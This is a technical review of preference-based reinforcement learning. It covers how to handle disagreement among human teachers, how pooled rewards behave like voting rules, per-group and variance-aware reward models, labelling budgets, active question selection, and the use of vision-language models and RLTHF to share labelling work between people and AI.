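Shi and colleagues measure every source against one ideal judge. When teachers want different things, no such judge exists, and methods that give more weight to people who agree with the majority will treat a minority's wishes as mistakes. If 60% of teachers want a walking robot to move fast and 40% want it to move steadily, TriTrust-PBRL, for example, could count the second group's answers as preferences for speed.

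### Telling different aims from mistakes

Teachers who want different things each tend to give the same answer when they see the same question again. They also fall into groups, so that people who choose a steady gait in one comparison usually choose it in others. They disagree about particular content, such as speed against steadiness, even when the clips clearly differ, whereas ordinary mistakes occur mostly when the clips are hard to tell apart.

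Researchers can measure how stable a disagreement is. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the rate at which two different teachers give opposite answers to a question, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the rate at which one teacher contradicts their own earlier answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the stable part of the disagreement. It is the variance, across teachers, of each teacher's average answer, where a choice of clip A counts as +1 and a choice of clip B as −1. The table shows four situations in which the answers split evenly between A and B.

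| What lies behind the even split | Two people disagree | One person switches | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half always want A and half always want B | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| The same two camps, but everyone slips 10% of the time | 50% | 18% | 0.64 |
| Nobody has a preference, but the software demands a choice | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If each person gives only one anonymous answer, all four situations look the same, however many people answer. Asking each person the same question several times reveals groups with stable, opposing preferences, but it doesn't separate people who waver from people who have no preference. Separating those requires an "equal" or "can't compare" button.

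In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, the software had 512 anonymous answers per question but was still close to guessing when it chose whether to average the answers, personalise the reward or ask again. Repeating questions or letting teachers abstain solved only part of the problem, but doing both solved it. The simulated data matched the theory's assumptions exactly.

The earlier measurement plan includes 100 repeats and 100 pairs that three teachers share. If teachers disagree with each other on 27% of pairs and with themselves on 12%, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. That is enough to show that some of the disagreement is stable, but not to identify which pairs it affects.

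Raters can also disagree consistently because they read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that separate rewards may suit people who value different things, but that the question needs rewriting if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Chhan and colleagues used patterns of agreement to detect minority groups in a crowd, but these patterns don't show whether a minority has a different goal or shares a misunderstanding of the task. Many clustering programs also return as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people's tastes vary gradually.

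Disagreements that depend on what the clips show are ambiguous too, because structured noise also depends on content. Teachers may disagree about a landing because half of them missed a stumble. A sensible check, which none of these studies ran, is to show everyone the stumble again in slow motion. If the teachers then agree, the split came from a mistake, but if they still disagree and both sides can explain their choice, they probably want different things.

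### A pooled reward works like a vote

Suppose the 60% who like the fast gait each gain 1 from it, compared with the steady gait, and the other 40% each lose 5. The average effect of choosing the fast gait is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4$$

If everyone answers according to their own preference, the fast gait still wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives it a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, higher than the other gait's, because a comparison records which gait a person prefers but not by how much. A policy that maximises this reward always walks fast, even though 40% of people prefer the other gait.

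Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled comparisons follow a voting rule called the Borda count. For each option $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$, the rule averages the probability $p(a,b)$ that a randomly chosen teacher prefers $a$ to each option $b$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The fitted reward ranks the options in the same order as their Borda counts. With two options, this is a majority vote. With three or more, the result can depend on which other options the teachers see. Suppose the software also shows clips of a slow shuffle. The 60% rank the gaits fast, steady, shuffle, and the 40% rank them steady, shuffle, fast. The table omits each gait's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

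| Gait | Wins against fast | Wins against steady | Wins against shuffle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Steady | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Shuffle | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The choice of clips has now put the steady gait first, although no teacher has changed their mind and 60% still prefer the fast one.

Teachers can also gain by lying. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer the shuffle to the steady gait, the steady gait's average drops to 40%, the shuffle's rises to 50%, and the fast gait wins. Paid contractors have little reason to lie, but people training a robot they will live with might.

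The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give every option any score. Deep reinforcement learning usually violates all three assumptions, so the exact voting rule may differ, but comparisons still don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The order is still correct when the hidden influences on people's answers vary in the same way for every option, as simple random errors of judgment may.

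Ignoring how strongly teachers hold their preferences hurts a minority with a serious need, but it also stops a few teachers with extreme preferences from overruling everyone else.

### Recovering how much people care

Barnett and colleagues' method used teachers' mistakes to estimate the size of a preference, and pooled labels can contain some of the same information. If teachers followed the Bradley–Terry formula with the gains and losses above, the fast gait would win only 44% of comparisons, because people who lose 5 would make far fewer mistakes than people who gain 1. The fast gait would win again if teachers were more careful. For example, if every gap were tripled before calculating the probabilities, the fast gait would win 57% of comparisons.

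Asking each person the same question several times makes better use of this effect. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeats it takes to rank options by average benefit. Simply averaging the standard estimates requires about four times as many answers from each person when the gap between two options halves. With Aiyer and Shao's best methods, each halving adds only a fixed number of repeats, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

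Those results assume that people's errors are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the researcher knows how error-prone people are. Real people remember their answers, so their errors are not independent when a question is repeated. Many platforms also collect too few comparisons from each person. An early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

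Graded answers are more direct, but one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so researchers who average the answers must assume that people's scales are comparable.

### What each option gives up

The table applies six approaches to the original choice between the fast and the steady gait.

| Approach | Gait in the example | What it gives up or needs |
|---|---|---|
| One reward from pooled comparisons | Fast | Ignores how much the 40% lose |
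| One reward that averages gains and losses | Steady | Needs a common scale for different people |
| A reward with a spread | Steady, if disagreement carries a large enough penalty | May reject unusual behaviour that most people like |
| A reward for each group | Fast for one group, steady for the other | Needs several policies and a way to place each user |
| The best outcome for the worst-off group | Steady | May sacrifice a large gain for the majority |
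| A reward for each person | Whichever that person prefers | Needs enough labels from everyone |

Separate rewards avoid the conflict if each person has their own robot. They don't help when one robot walks through a shared ward.

### Rewards with a spread

A reward with a spread has a mean and a standard deviation for each behaviour. If option $a$ has mean $r_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, a common version predicts

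$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_a-r_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The policy can then avoid behaviour with a wide spread, for instance by maximising a low percentile of the predicted reward instead of the mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on chatbot comparisons in which half the labels rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. The training data didn't indicate which standard each label used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the lowest 1% of a learned distribution of scores cut this to 13% or 20%, depending on the version, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. Ranking by the mean of the distribution raised the harmful rate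 to at least 30%, so the benefit came from using the low end of the distribution.

Comparisons reveal only the gap in means relative to the combined spread, so they contain limited information about the spread itself. If two options have means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the first is predicted to win 92% of the time. The prediction is the same for means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale with two anchors, which are thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good", using the share of each option's judgments above each threshold.

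The shares of people who call a gait "acceptable" and "good" are enough to determine its mean and standard deviation. With "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1, a gait that 84% of people call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 doesn't change which option has the best mean or the best low percentile, so the missing scale alone needn't harm a policy. The more practical problem is that a network may fail to learn the mean and standard deviation separately. Without anchors, Fang and colleagues' model learned means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated, and adding anchors weakened the correlation.

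Anchors also raised accuracy in most of the language-model tests. On one dataset, a version with anchors scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but on a second benchmark it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3%. The anchor labels came from other reward models or AI judges, and the ordinary model didn't receive them, so some of the gain may come from the judges' knowledge rather than from a better estimate of disagreement. Labels from an AI judge also don't measure how much people disagree.

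### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show how a single reward can fail a minority of users. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes and trained one reward model on labels from both.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
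| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With twice as many users in the majority, the model already predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss.

MaxMin-RLHF instead starts with several reward models. It assigns each user to the model that best fits their labels, retrains every model on its own users, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. During policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

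In one test, this policy beat its starting model in 57.5% of contests by one group's standard and 60.0% by the other's. With a single reward trained on equal amounts of data from both groups, the win rates were 56.0% and 52.0%. With one trained on a 10:1 mixture, they were 55.1% and 45.1%. GPT-4 again judged the contests, and the test used only 50 prompts.

The majority lost nothing in that test, but this depends on how much the groups' wishes conflict. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. A review can be both, whereas a robot can't use the fast and the steady gait at once. MaxMin would still choose the steady gait if the fast one made the 40% lose only 0.1 each, even though the fast gait's average gain would then be 0.56. Because MaxMin compares rewards across groups, a group can also be given too much weight just because its reward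 model produces lower numbers.

### Group and personal rewards for robots

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test on simulated robots. Its method, PREC, divides users into a chosen number of groups and trains one policy for each group. The researchers argue that a separate policy for each user is hard to check before release. US regulators, for example, require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered exoskeletons intended for medical use.

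PREC first trains a network to predict how the robot moves, using everyone's clips but none of their labels. It then sorts users into groups much as MaxMin-RLHF does, except that each user also slightly influences the other groups' reward models. This keeps a small group's reward model from learning its members' individual mistakes. On the Walker, it raised the average score of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.36 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

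The 30 users were scripted teachers who rated clips as good or bad. For the Hopper and the Walker, they differed in how much they valued saving energy, staying upright and stepping regularly, and each gave 50 labels. With three or five groups, PREC did better than both a pooled reward and personal rewards on mean satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean (Nash welfare), which penalises inequality. These results largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

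Personal rewards did worse because 50 labels are too few to learn a reward reliably. Three equal groups would have 500 labels each, but each group's reward would treat ten slightly different people alike. Personal rewards should do better as each person gives more labels. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested PREC on real people, whose reasons may not reduce to three measurable criteria.

### Several reward models for one crowd

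*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real crowd labels. Its reward model contains four smaller models, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given clip. One expert might specialise in stability and another in forward progress.

Agents trained with labels from 100 annotators averaged 84.3 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 77.4 for the same design with labels from a single expert. The difference almost vanished when Yuan and colleagues took the same number of labels from only ten annotators. It was also small on five robot-arm tasks, at 74.6% success against 73.4%, and agents trained with the single expert's labels were clearly better at opening a door. The researchers think annotators use much the same criteria on such tasks.

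PrefMoE's router takes the clip as input, but not the identity of the person who labelled it. If two people want different things from the same clip, PrefMoE still produces one reward for both, so it is a more flexible pooled reward rather than a separate reward for each group. It also handled extra randomly flipped labels better than the single expert did, so some of its advantage may come from tolerating labelling mistakes. The scores measured success at each benchmark's task, not whether the annotators got what they wanted.

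### Should researchers preserve disagreement?

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement often contains information that training should keep. For instance, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Choosing only one date hides an answer that is valid from another point of view.

In their study, 20 Malaysians judged chatbot responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one of the same responses. This is weak evidence of real agreement, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting them independently at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some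 of the discarded answers reflected coherent local views.

Asking teachers which gaits are acceptable can reveal a moderately fast one that both camps would accept, while asking only which of two clips is better can make the camps look further apart than they are.

Ghafouri and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of treating every answer as a view worth preserving. They cite a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions months apart and many replied almost at random. As with the unstable ratings in PRISM, a personal reward trained on such answers would fit noise as if it were the person's taste. But an unstable answer can still reflect a weak preference that training can reasonably use, as when someone picks the steady gait in 75% of situations.

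These positions conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can keep each teacher's identity and original answers, which takes little effort. They can then give a group its own reward only if it still disagrees with the other teachers when asked the same questions again, and its reasons make sense. They can't check this if they merge the labels at the start.

### Choices that are about values

A better reward model can estimate how many people want speed and perhaps how much they care, but those estimates don't settle whether a small gain for 60 people justifies a large loss for 40. Pooling comparisons, averaging and MaxMin each handle that tradeoff differently, and each could fit the labels perfectly.

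Someone also has to decide whose wishes count. The people who label clips, the people who use the robot, and the people who share a pavement with it may all be different. If a nurse wants a fast robot and a patient is afraid of being knocked over, their wishes shouldn't necessarily get equal weight. Some wishes, such as a teacher's wish to see the robot startle people, may deserve no weight.

The number of groups is also partly a question of values. More groups fit people's wishes more closely, but each needs its own labels, testing and policy, so somebody has to decide how large a minority must be to get its own reward. The people responsible should choose these rules and write them down before training, because afterward they may be drawn to whichever rule makes the finished policy look best.

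## Planning how many labels to collect and when

Every reward, whether for a group or a single person, needs its own labels, so cost limits how closely a project can follow its teachers' wishes. This cost was low in early experiments. In 2017, simulated robots learned from 700 quick comparisons per task and Atari agents from 5,500. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 Atari labels took five hours of work, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. Because labour already cost about as much as computing, they expected little benefit from reducing the number of labels further. Reducing it does matter when each judgment takes minutes or hours.

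### Label counts since 2017

Human labels on the 2017 robot tasks were sometimes only half as useful as scripted ones, so a method that needs 700 scripted labels may need up to 1,400 human labels.

Later methods use very different numbers of labels. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) taught a simulated four-legged robot postures and gaits with hundreds of comparisons, about a tenth of what earlier methods needed. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) allowed 2,000 questions for each of eight robot-arm tasks and used a language model to answer them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) fitted reward models to 68 comparisons per task. The table shows how long a person would need at four seconds per label.

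| Task | Labels | Who answered | Time at four seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | 700 | People | 47 minutes |
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 | People | 6.1 hours |
| Simulated walking with PEBBLE, 2021 | 1,400 | Scripted teacher | 1.6 hours |
| Real arm picking up objects with HuGE, 2023 | About 130 | One person | 9 minutes |
| Simulated hammering with RIME, 30% errors, 2024 | 80,000 | Scripted teacher | 89 hours |
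| Simulated arm tasks, 2025 | 2,000 | Language model | 2.2 hours |
| Recorded robot behaviour, 2026 | 68 | Scripted teacher | 5 minutes |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers. The real robot arm started from five demonstrations. Zhou and Biyik's agents learned from fixed recordings, so their labels never had to cover new behaviour.

### Working out a budget

At four seconds each, 900 labels take one hour. If each label takes an hour, the same number takes one person more than 22 working weeks.

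Mistakes and unanswered questions add to this. If a share $u$ of questions gets the answer "can't tell" and a share $e$ of the remaining answers is wrong at random, a project that would need $N$ correct labels needs about

$$\frac{N}{(1-u)(1-2e)^2}$$

questions.

| Quality of the answers | Questions | Four seconds each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 900 | 1 hour | 900 hours |
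| 20% wrong | 2,500 | 2.8 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 30% "can't tell", and 20% of the rest wrong | 3,571 | 4 hours | 3,571 hours |

At an expert's rate of $100 an hour, the last row costs about $357,000 if each judgment takes an hour, and $400 if it takes four seconds. A pilot test gives estimates of $u$ and $e$. The resulting estimate is still optimistic because reward models memorise some of the wrong labels. The formula also doesn't apply to mistakes that teachers share.

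When planning a budget, researchers should compare forms of feedback per minute of people's time rather than per label. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) did this by measuring how long each kind of answer took. After 20 minutes of feedback, agents taught with comparisons did considerably better than agents taught with sparse labels, even though a sparse label takes less time to give. But comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety. The only method that stood out on safety after 40 minutes also used people's justifications.

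### Spreading labels over training

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the agent that repeated endless Pong rallies had received all its labels at the start of training. They usually collected labels quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far. Under this schedule, each doubling of the training time gets the same number of labels. Suppose a project collects 175 of its 700 labels before training and the rest between one million and eight million steps. The training time doubles three times in that period, so the project collects 175 labels between one and two million steps, 175 between two and four million, and 175 between four and eight million. The early labels give the agent a usable goal, and the later ones cover what it has learned to do since.

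People don't keep to labelling schedules very well. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported that progress on the Hopper task was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. They also suspected that uneven labelling on the Atari games had concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

Teachers also have to wait for the agent. In DAPPER, a round of ten questions would take a person about 70 seconds, and training the next policy takes 12 to 13 minutes. At that pace, 300 answers mean 35 minutes of work spread over almost seven hours. Shortening the training between rounds can save time, but not if it is cut too far. When Kadokawa and colleagues cut it to a tenth for a standard method, the method finished in about 40% of its original time, though DAPPER was still twice as fast. When they cut it to a thirtieth, the standard method needed so many more rounds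 that the total time rose again. Teaching several agents in turn is a better use of the teacher's time.

It is also sensible to save some labels, perhaps a fifth, for the final policy, so that the teacher can still correct any new bad behavior in that policy.

### Why the most uncertain pairs can be a poor choice

Asking the teacher about the pairs on which the reward model is least certain can save labels if the model is uncertain because it lacks information. But the model may also be uncertain because the two clips are about equally good, in which case the teacher will find the question hard too and the answer will teach the model little.

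A measure called information gain tries to separate the two cases. It uses several versions of the reward model that all fit the labels so far. If version $i$ gives clip A a probability $p_i$ of being preferred, and $\bar p$ is the average over all versions, the expected gain from asking is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p_i)$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose every version gives A a 50% chance. The average is 50% and $H(\bar p)$ is 1 bit, but each version is just as uncertain, so the gain is zero. If half the versions give A a 90% chance and the others 10%, the average is again 50%, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A rule that looks only at the average would treat these two questions as equally useful.

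Zhou and Biyik tested three rules for selecting questions with five ways of representing the reward model's uncertainty. With scripted labels, only information gain did at least as well as random selection for all five. Its benefit was large for a group of separately trained networks, the usual approach in robot learning, but not statistically significant for Zhou and Biyik's own method, which already did well with random questions.

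Even information gain assumes that the teacher can see the difference between the clips. Two versions of the reward model may disagree strongly about a three-centimetre difference in a robot's height that nobody notices on video.

### Asking questions that people can answer

Kadokawa and colleagues measured how often people can't decide between two videos. Five people watched a reference video of a walking robot and were asked which of two other videos was closer to it in body height and tilt. Each person answered 105 questions, taking about seven seconds per answer. They chose "can't decide" around 60% of the time when the two videos were about equally close to the reference, but everyone could decide when the difference was large.

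When people did pick a clip, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the closest pairs, so the "can't decide" button was very useful. Suppose people skip 60% of questions and get 20% of the rest wrong. If they had to guess instead of skipping, 38% of their answers would be wrong. By the formula above, each question is worth about 2.5 times as much with the button as without it.

DAPPER uses these "can't decide" answers to choose better questions. A separate network learns from them to predict whether a person could tell two policies apart. After each reward update, DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch and compares it with an earlier one, so that the clips don't just show small variations of the same gait. The new policy also receives a bonus for behaviour that is easy to distinguish from earlier policies' behaviour. On the hardest setting, leaving out this bonus more than tripled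 the number of questions. But always choosing the easiest pairs was also inefficient, because the questions became too similar.

The comparisons between methods used a scripted teacher with thresholds based on the five people's answers. The script returned "can't decide" on close pairs and never picked the wrong clip, so the tenfold saving may be smaller with human teachers.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in one score by multiplying the information gain by the predicted chance of getting an answer. A pair with a gain of 0.5 bits and a 30% chance of an answer scores 0.15, while one with 0.3 bits and a 90% chance scores 0.27, so the software asks about the second pair. A vision-language model served as the teacher. Agents succeeded in about 88% of attempts on six robot-arm tasks, compared with 65% for the best earlier method of this kind. SPEAR also used the model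 to write a rough reward to guide early exploration, so better questions explain only part of the improvement.

### Question selection with real crowd labels

Zhou and Biyik repeated their test with the crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues had collected. This time, none of the five methods did better with selected questions than with random ones, and no reward model predicted the labels well.

They blame differences in taste among the crowd workers, since all five methods assume a single teacher. Pairs too close for the workers to judge might have the same effect, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, savings measured with a scripted teacher may not hold with a crowd.

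Predicting preferences better didn't lead to better policies either. With scripted labels, the five methods differed clearly in how well they predicted the teacher's choices, but agents trained on their rewards performed about equally well.

Explaining a question may also help the teacher answer it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directs comparisons at the features that a person's earlier teaching covered poorly, and tells the person which features to look at. In simulation, targeting questions this way, without the explanations, performed up to 30.8% better than standard selection when few questions were asked.

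A cautious team would choose half its pairs at random and half with a selection rule, then compare reward models trained on each half. The random half also gives a less biased estimate of the teachers' error rate, because a selection rule can pick mostly unusually hard or easy pairs.

### Vision-language models as teachers

An AI model can answer thousands of questions tirelessly, but some of its mistakes resemble those of people. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* measured this with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that newer ones have since surpassed. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), where higher returns are closer to zero, and pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm (Soccer). For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with the same share of errors placed at random.

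| Model size and task | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, CartPole | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion, CartPole | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion, CartPole | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| 7 billion parameters, Soccer | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| 32 billion, Soccer | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| 72 billion, Soccer | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

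The smallest model got almost half the CartPole labels wrong, yet its agent learned far more than the one trained on labels with random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, where a wrong label does little harm, and its labels on clearly different images were still useful. In Soccer, none of the agents learned the task. The results for the two larger models come from single runs, so the differences between them mean little.

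Accuracy also depends on which videos the labeler is asked to compare. Kadokawa and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of robot videos using three still frames from each. When both videos came from a single policy, as is usual, 62% of its labels were correct and the agent learned almost nothing. Accuracy rose to 85% with DAPPER's more distinct pairs, and the agent reached the target posture. GPT-5 rarely chose "can't decide" on its own, so the researchers instructed it to estimate the robot's height and tilt in each frame and run a statistical test on the difference.

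### Language-model labels at 70% accuracy

Tu and colleagues used a cheaper language model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the positions of the arm and the objects as text. In a button-pressing task, 58% of its labels agreed with a scripted teacher, and the robot performed poorly throughout training. Two changes raised this to 72%:

- The software asked every question twice, with the clips in the opposite order, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This alone raised agreement to 65%. Keeping the discarded pairs as ties made learning worse.
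- The language model also wrote an imaginary path that reached the goal more directly than the better clip. The software recorded the imaginary path as the winner and added the pair to the training data. As the agent improved, its clips became more varied and easier to judge.

Across four tasks, agreement was between 65% and 72%, and the order check discarded 34% to 38% of pairs. In the button task, the check discarded 37% of pairs, but it would have discarded about 47% if the model's mistakes in the two orders had been independent. The model apparently repeats some of its mistakes whichever clip comes first.

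The button task's 2,000 questions would be only as useful as about 250 correct labels, by the formula for random errors. But across all eight tasks, the agents did about as well as PEBBLE agents given 2,000 labels from an error-free scripted teacher. The imaginary paths gave the agents extra guidance, and many of the errors may have been on pairs where the answer hardly mattered. The larger GPT-4o gave more accurate labels and labeled more pairs as ties, but cost about 20 times as much.

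### Mistakes that people and AI models share

AI models and people both struggle with clips that look alike, and both can miss the ball in the Soccer task when the goal almost hides it. If both miss it, comparing AI labels with human ones won't reveal the mistake.

Other mistakes are more typical of models. Wu and colleagues found that their model tended to prefer whichever clip came second, and mixed up details from the two clips. They reduced both problems by having the model describe each clip separately before comparing them. GPT-5 seldom chose "can't decide", an option people use readily when it is offered, so a model picking a winner is weak evidence that it can detect a difference.

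### Sending the hard cases to people

If an AI model gets the easy pairs right, people can concentrate on the others. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this with two existing sets of human preferences, HH-RLHF for chatbot answers and TL;DR for summaries:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The software ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
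3. It reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and sends the next group in the ranking to people.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels with the strongest agreement. The process then repeats.

With human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Without new human labels, repeating the process hardly improved accuracy.

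Language models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained on human labels alone. For chatbot answers, they beat their starting version in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for models trained on human labels. For summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method left out some of the noisy human labels. However, another language model judged the comparisons, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences.

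The saving in human time is probably smaller than the saving in labels. The "human" answers came from the existing datasets, so nobody timed people on the hard pairs. If a hard pair takes three times as long as an average one, labeling 6% of the pairs would take 18% of the time needed to label them all. People may also make more mistakes on hard pairs.

Like a noise filter, the method misses mistakes that the reward model has already learned, in this case from GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a sample, less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the pairs with strong agreement. This check can reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task but will probably miss a consistent error on a rare kind of pair.

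### Does more preference data keep helping?

RLTHF also shows how the benefit of human labels shrinks as more are added. In one experiment on a quarter of the dataset, Xu and colleagues added human labels in batches, each covering 4% of the pairs in that quarter.

| Pairs with human labels | Accuracy, chatbot answers | Accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| 4% | 79.9% | 78.1% |
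| 8% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| 12% | 84.7% | 82.5% |
| 16% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The first batch raised accuracy by 4.9 points for chatbot answers and 3.4 for summaries, while the fifth added 0.1 and 0.4. The method sends the most suspicious labels to people first, so later batches should add somewhat less.

This fits the rule Aouad and colleagues found for language models, under which going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels would raise the best achievable gain by only about 15%. The evidence from robots is more mixed. Ten times as many labels barely helped RIME on the Walker when 40% of the labels were wrong. But in 2017, increasing a scripted teacher's labels from 700 to 1,400 was enough to slightly outperform training on the true reward.

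More labels about familiar behaviour soon add little, but a few labels about behaviour the agent has just started can still correct a serious mistake. A team can check whether more labels are helping by training agents on a quarter, half and all of its labels, with several runs for each amount. If going from half to all of the labels improved the policy by less than the usual difference between runs, doubling the number again with the same kind of label is unlikely to be worth the money.

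### Dividing the work

Language-model developers use human labels, AI labels and automatic checks, such as running a program's tests. RLTHF, a research method developed mostly by Microsoft researchers, is one detailed proposal for dividing labelling between people and AI, but it doesn't show how Microsoft or other leading developers split the work for their own products. The table gives a reasonable division based on the experiments above.

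| What needs judging | Who or what should judge it | What people should still check |
|---|---|---|
| A result that a sensor or test can confirm | An automatic check | Failures that pass the check |
| A clear, visible difference | An AI model, asked in both orders | A random sample of its labels |
| A pair on which the AI label and the reward model conflict | People | Some of the same pairs a second time |
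| What counts as good behaviour | People | Whether the written instructions match their wishes |

### What money can and can't buy

Hiring more people can shorten most of the wait. If 2,500 judgments take an hour each, 25 people can finish them in 100 hours. They can't make all the judgments in one batch, because the later ones concern behaviour that the agent hasn't produced yet. With ten rounds of 250 judgments, each round takes at least ten hours, plus the time to train the next policy.

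Buying ten times as many independent labels cuts the random error in an estimate to about a third. Money can also pay for specialists, longer inspections, a second camera or a force sensor, any of which may let people answer questions they otherwise couldn't.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct a mistake that every teacher makes, and a million AI labels that repeat it only make the reward model more confident. More labels also can't settle a comparison when people have no preference, when the consequences haven't happened yet, or when nobody has decided whether a robot's speed matters more than its steadiness. If all the teachers in a pilot fail the same known-answer questions, the next $10,000 should go towards giving them a better view of the task before anyone buys more labels.
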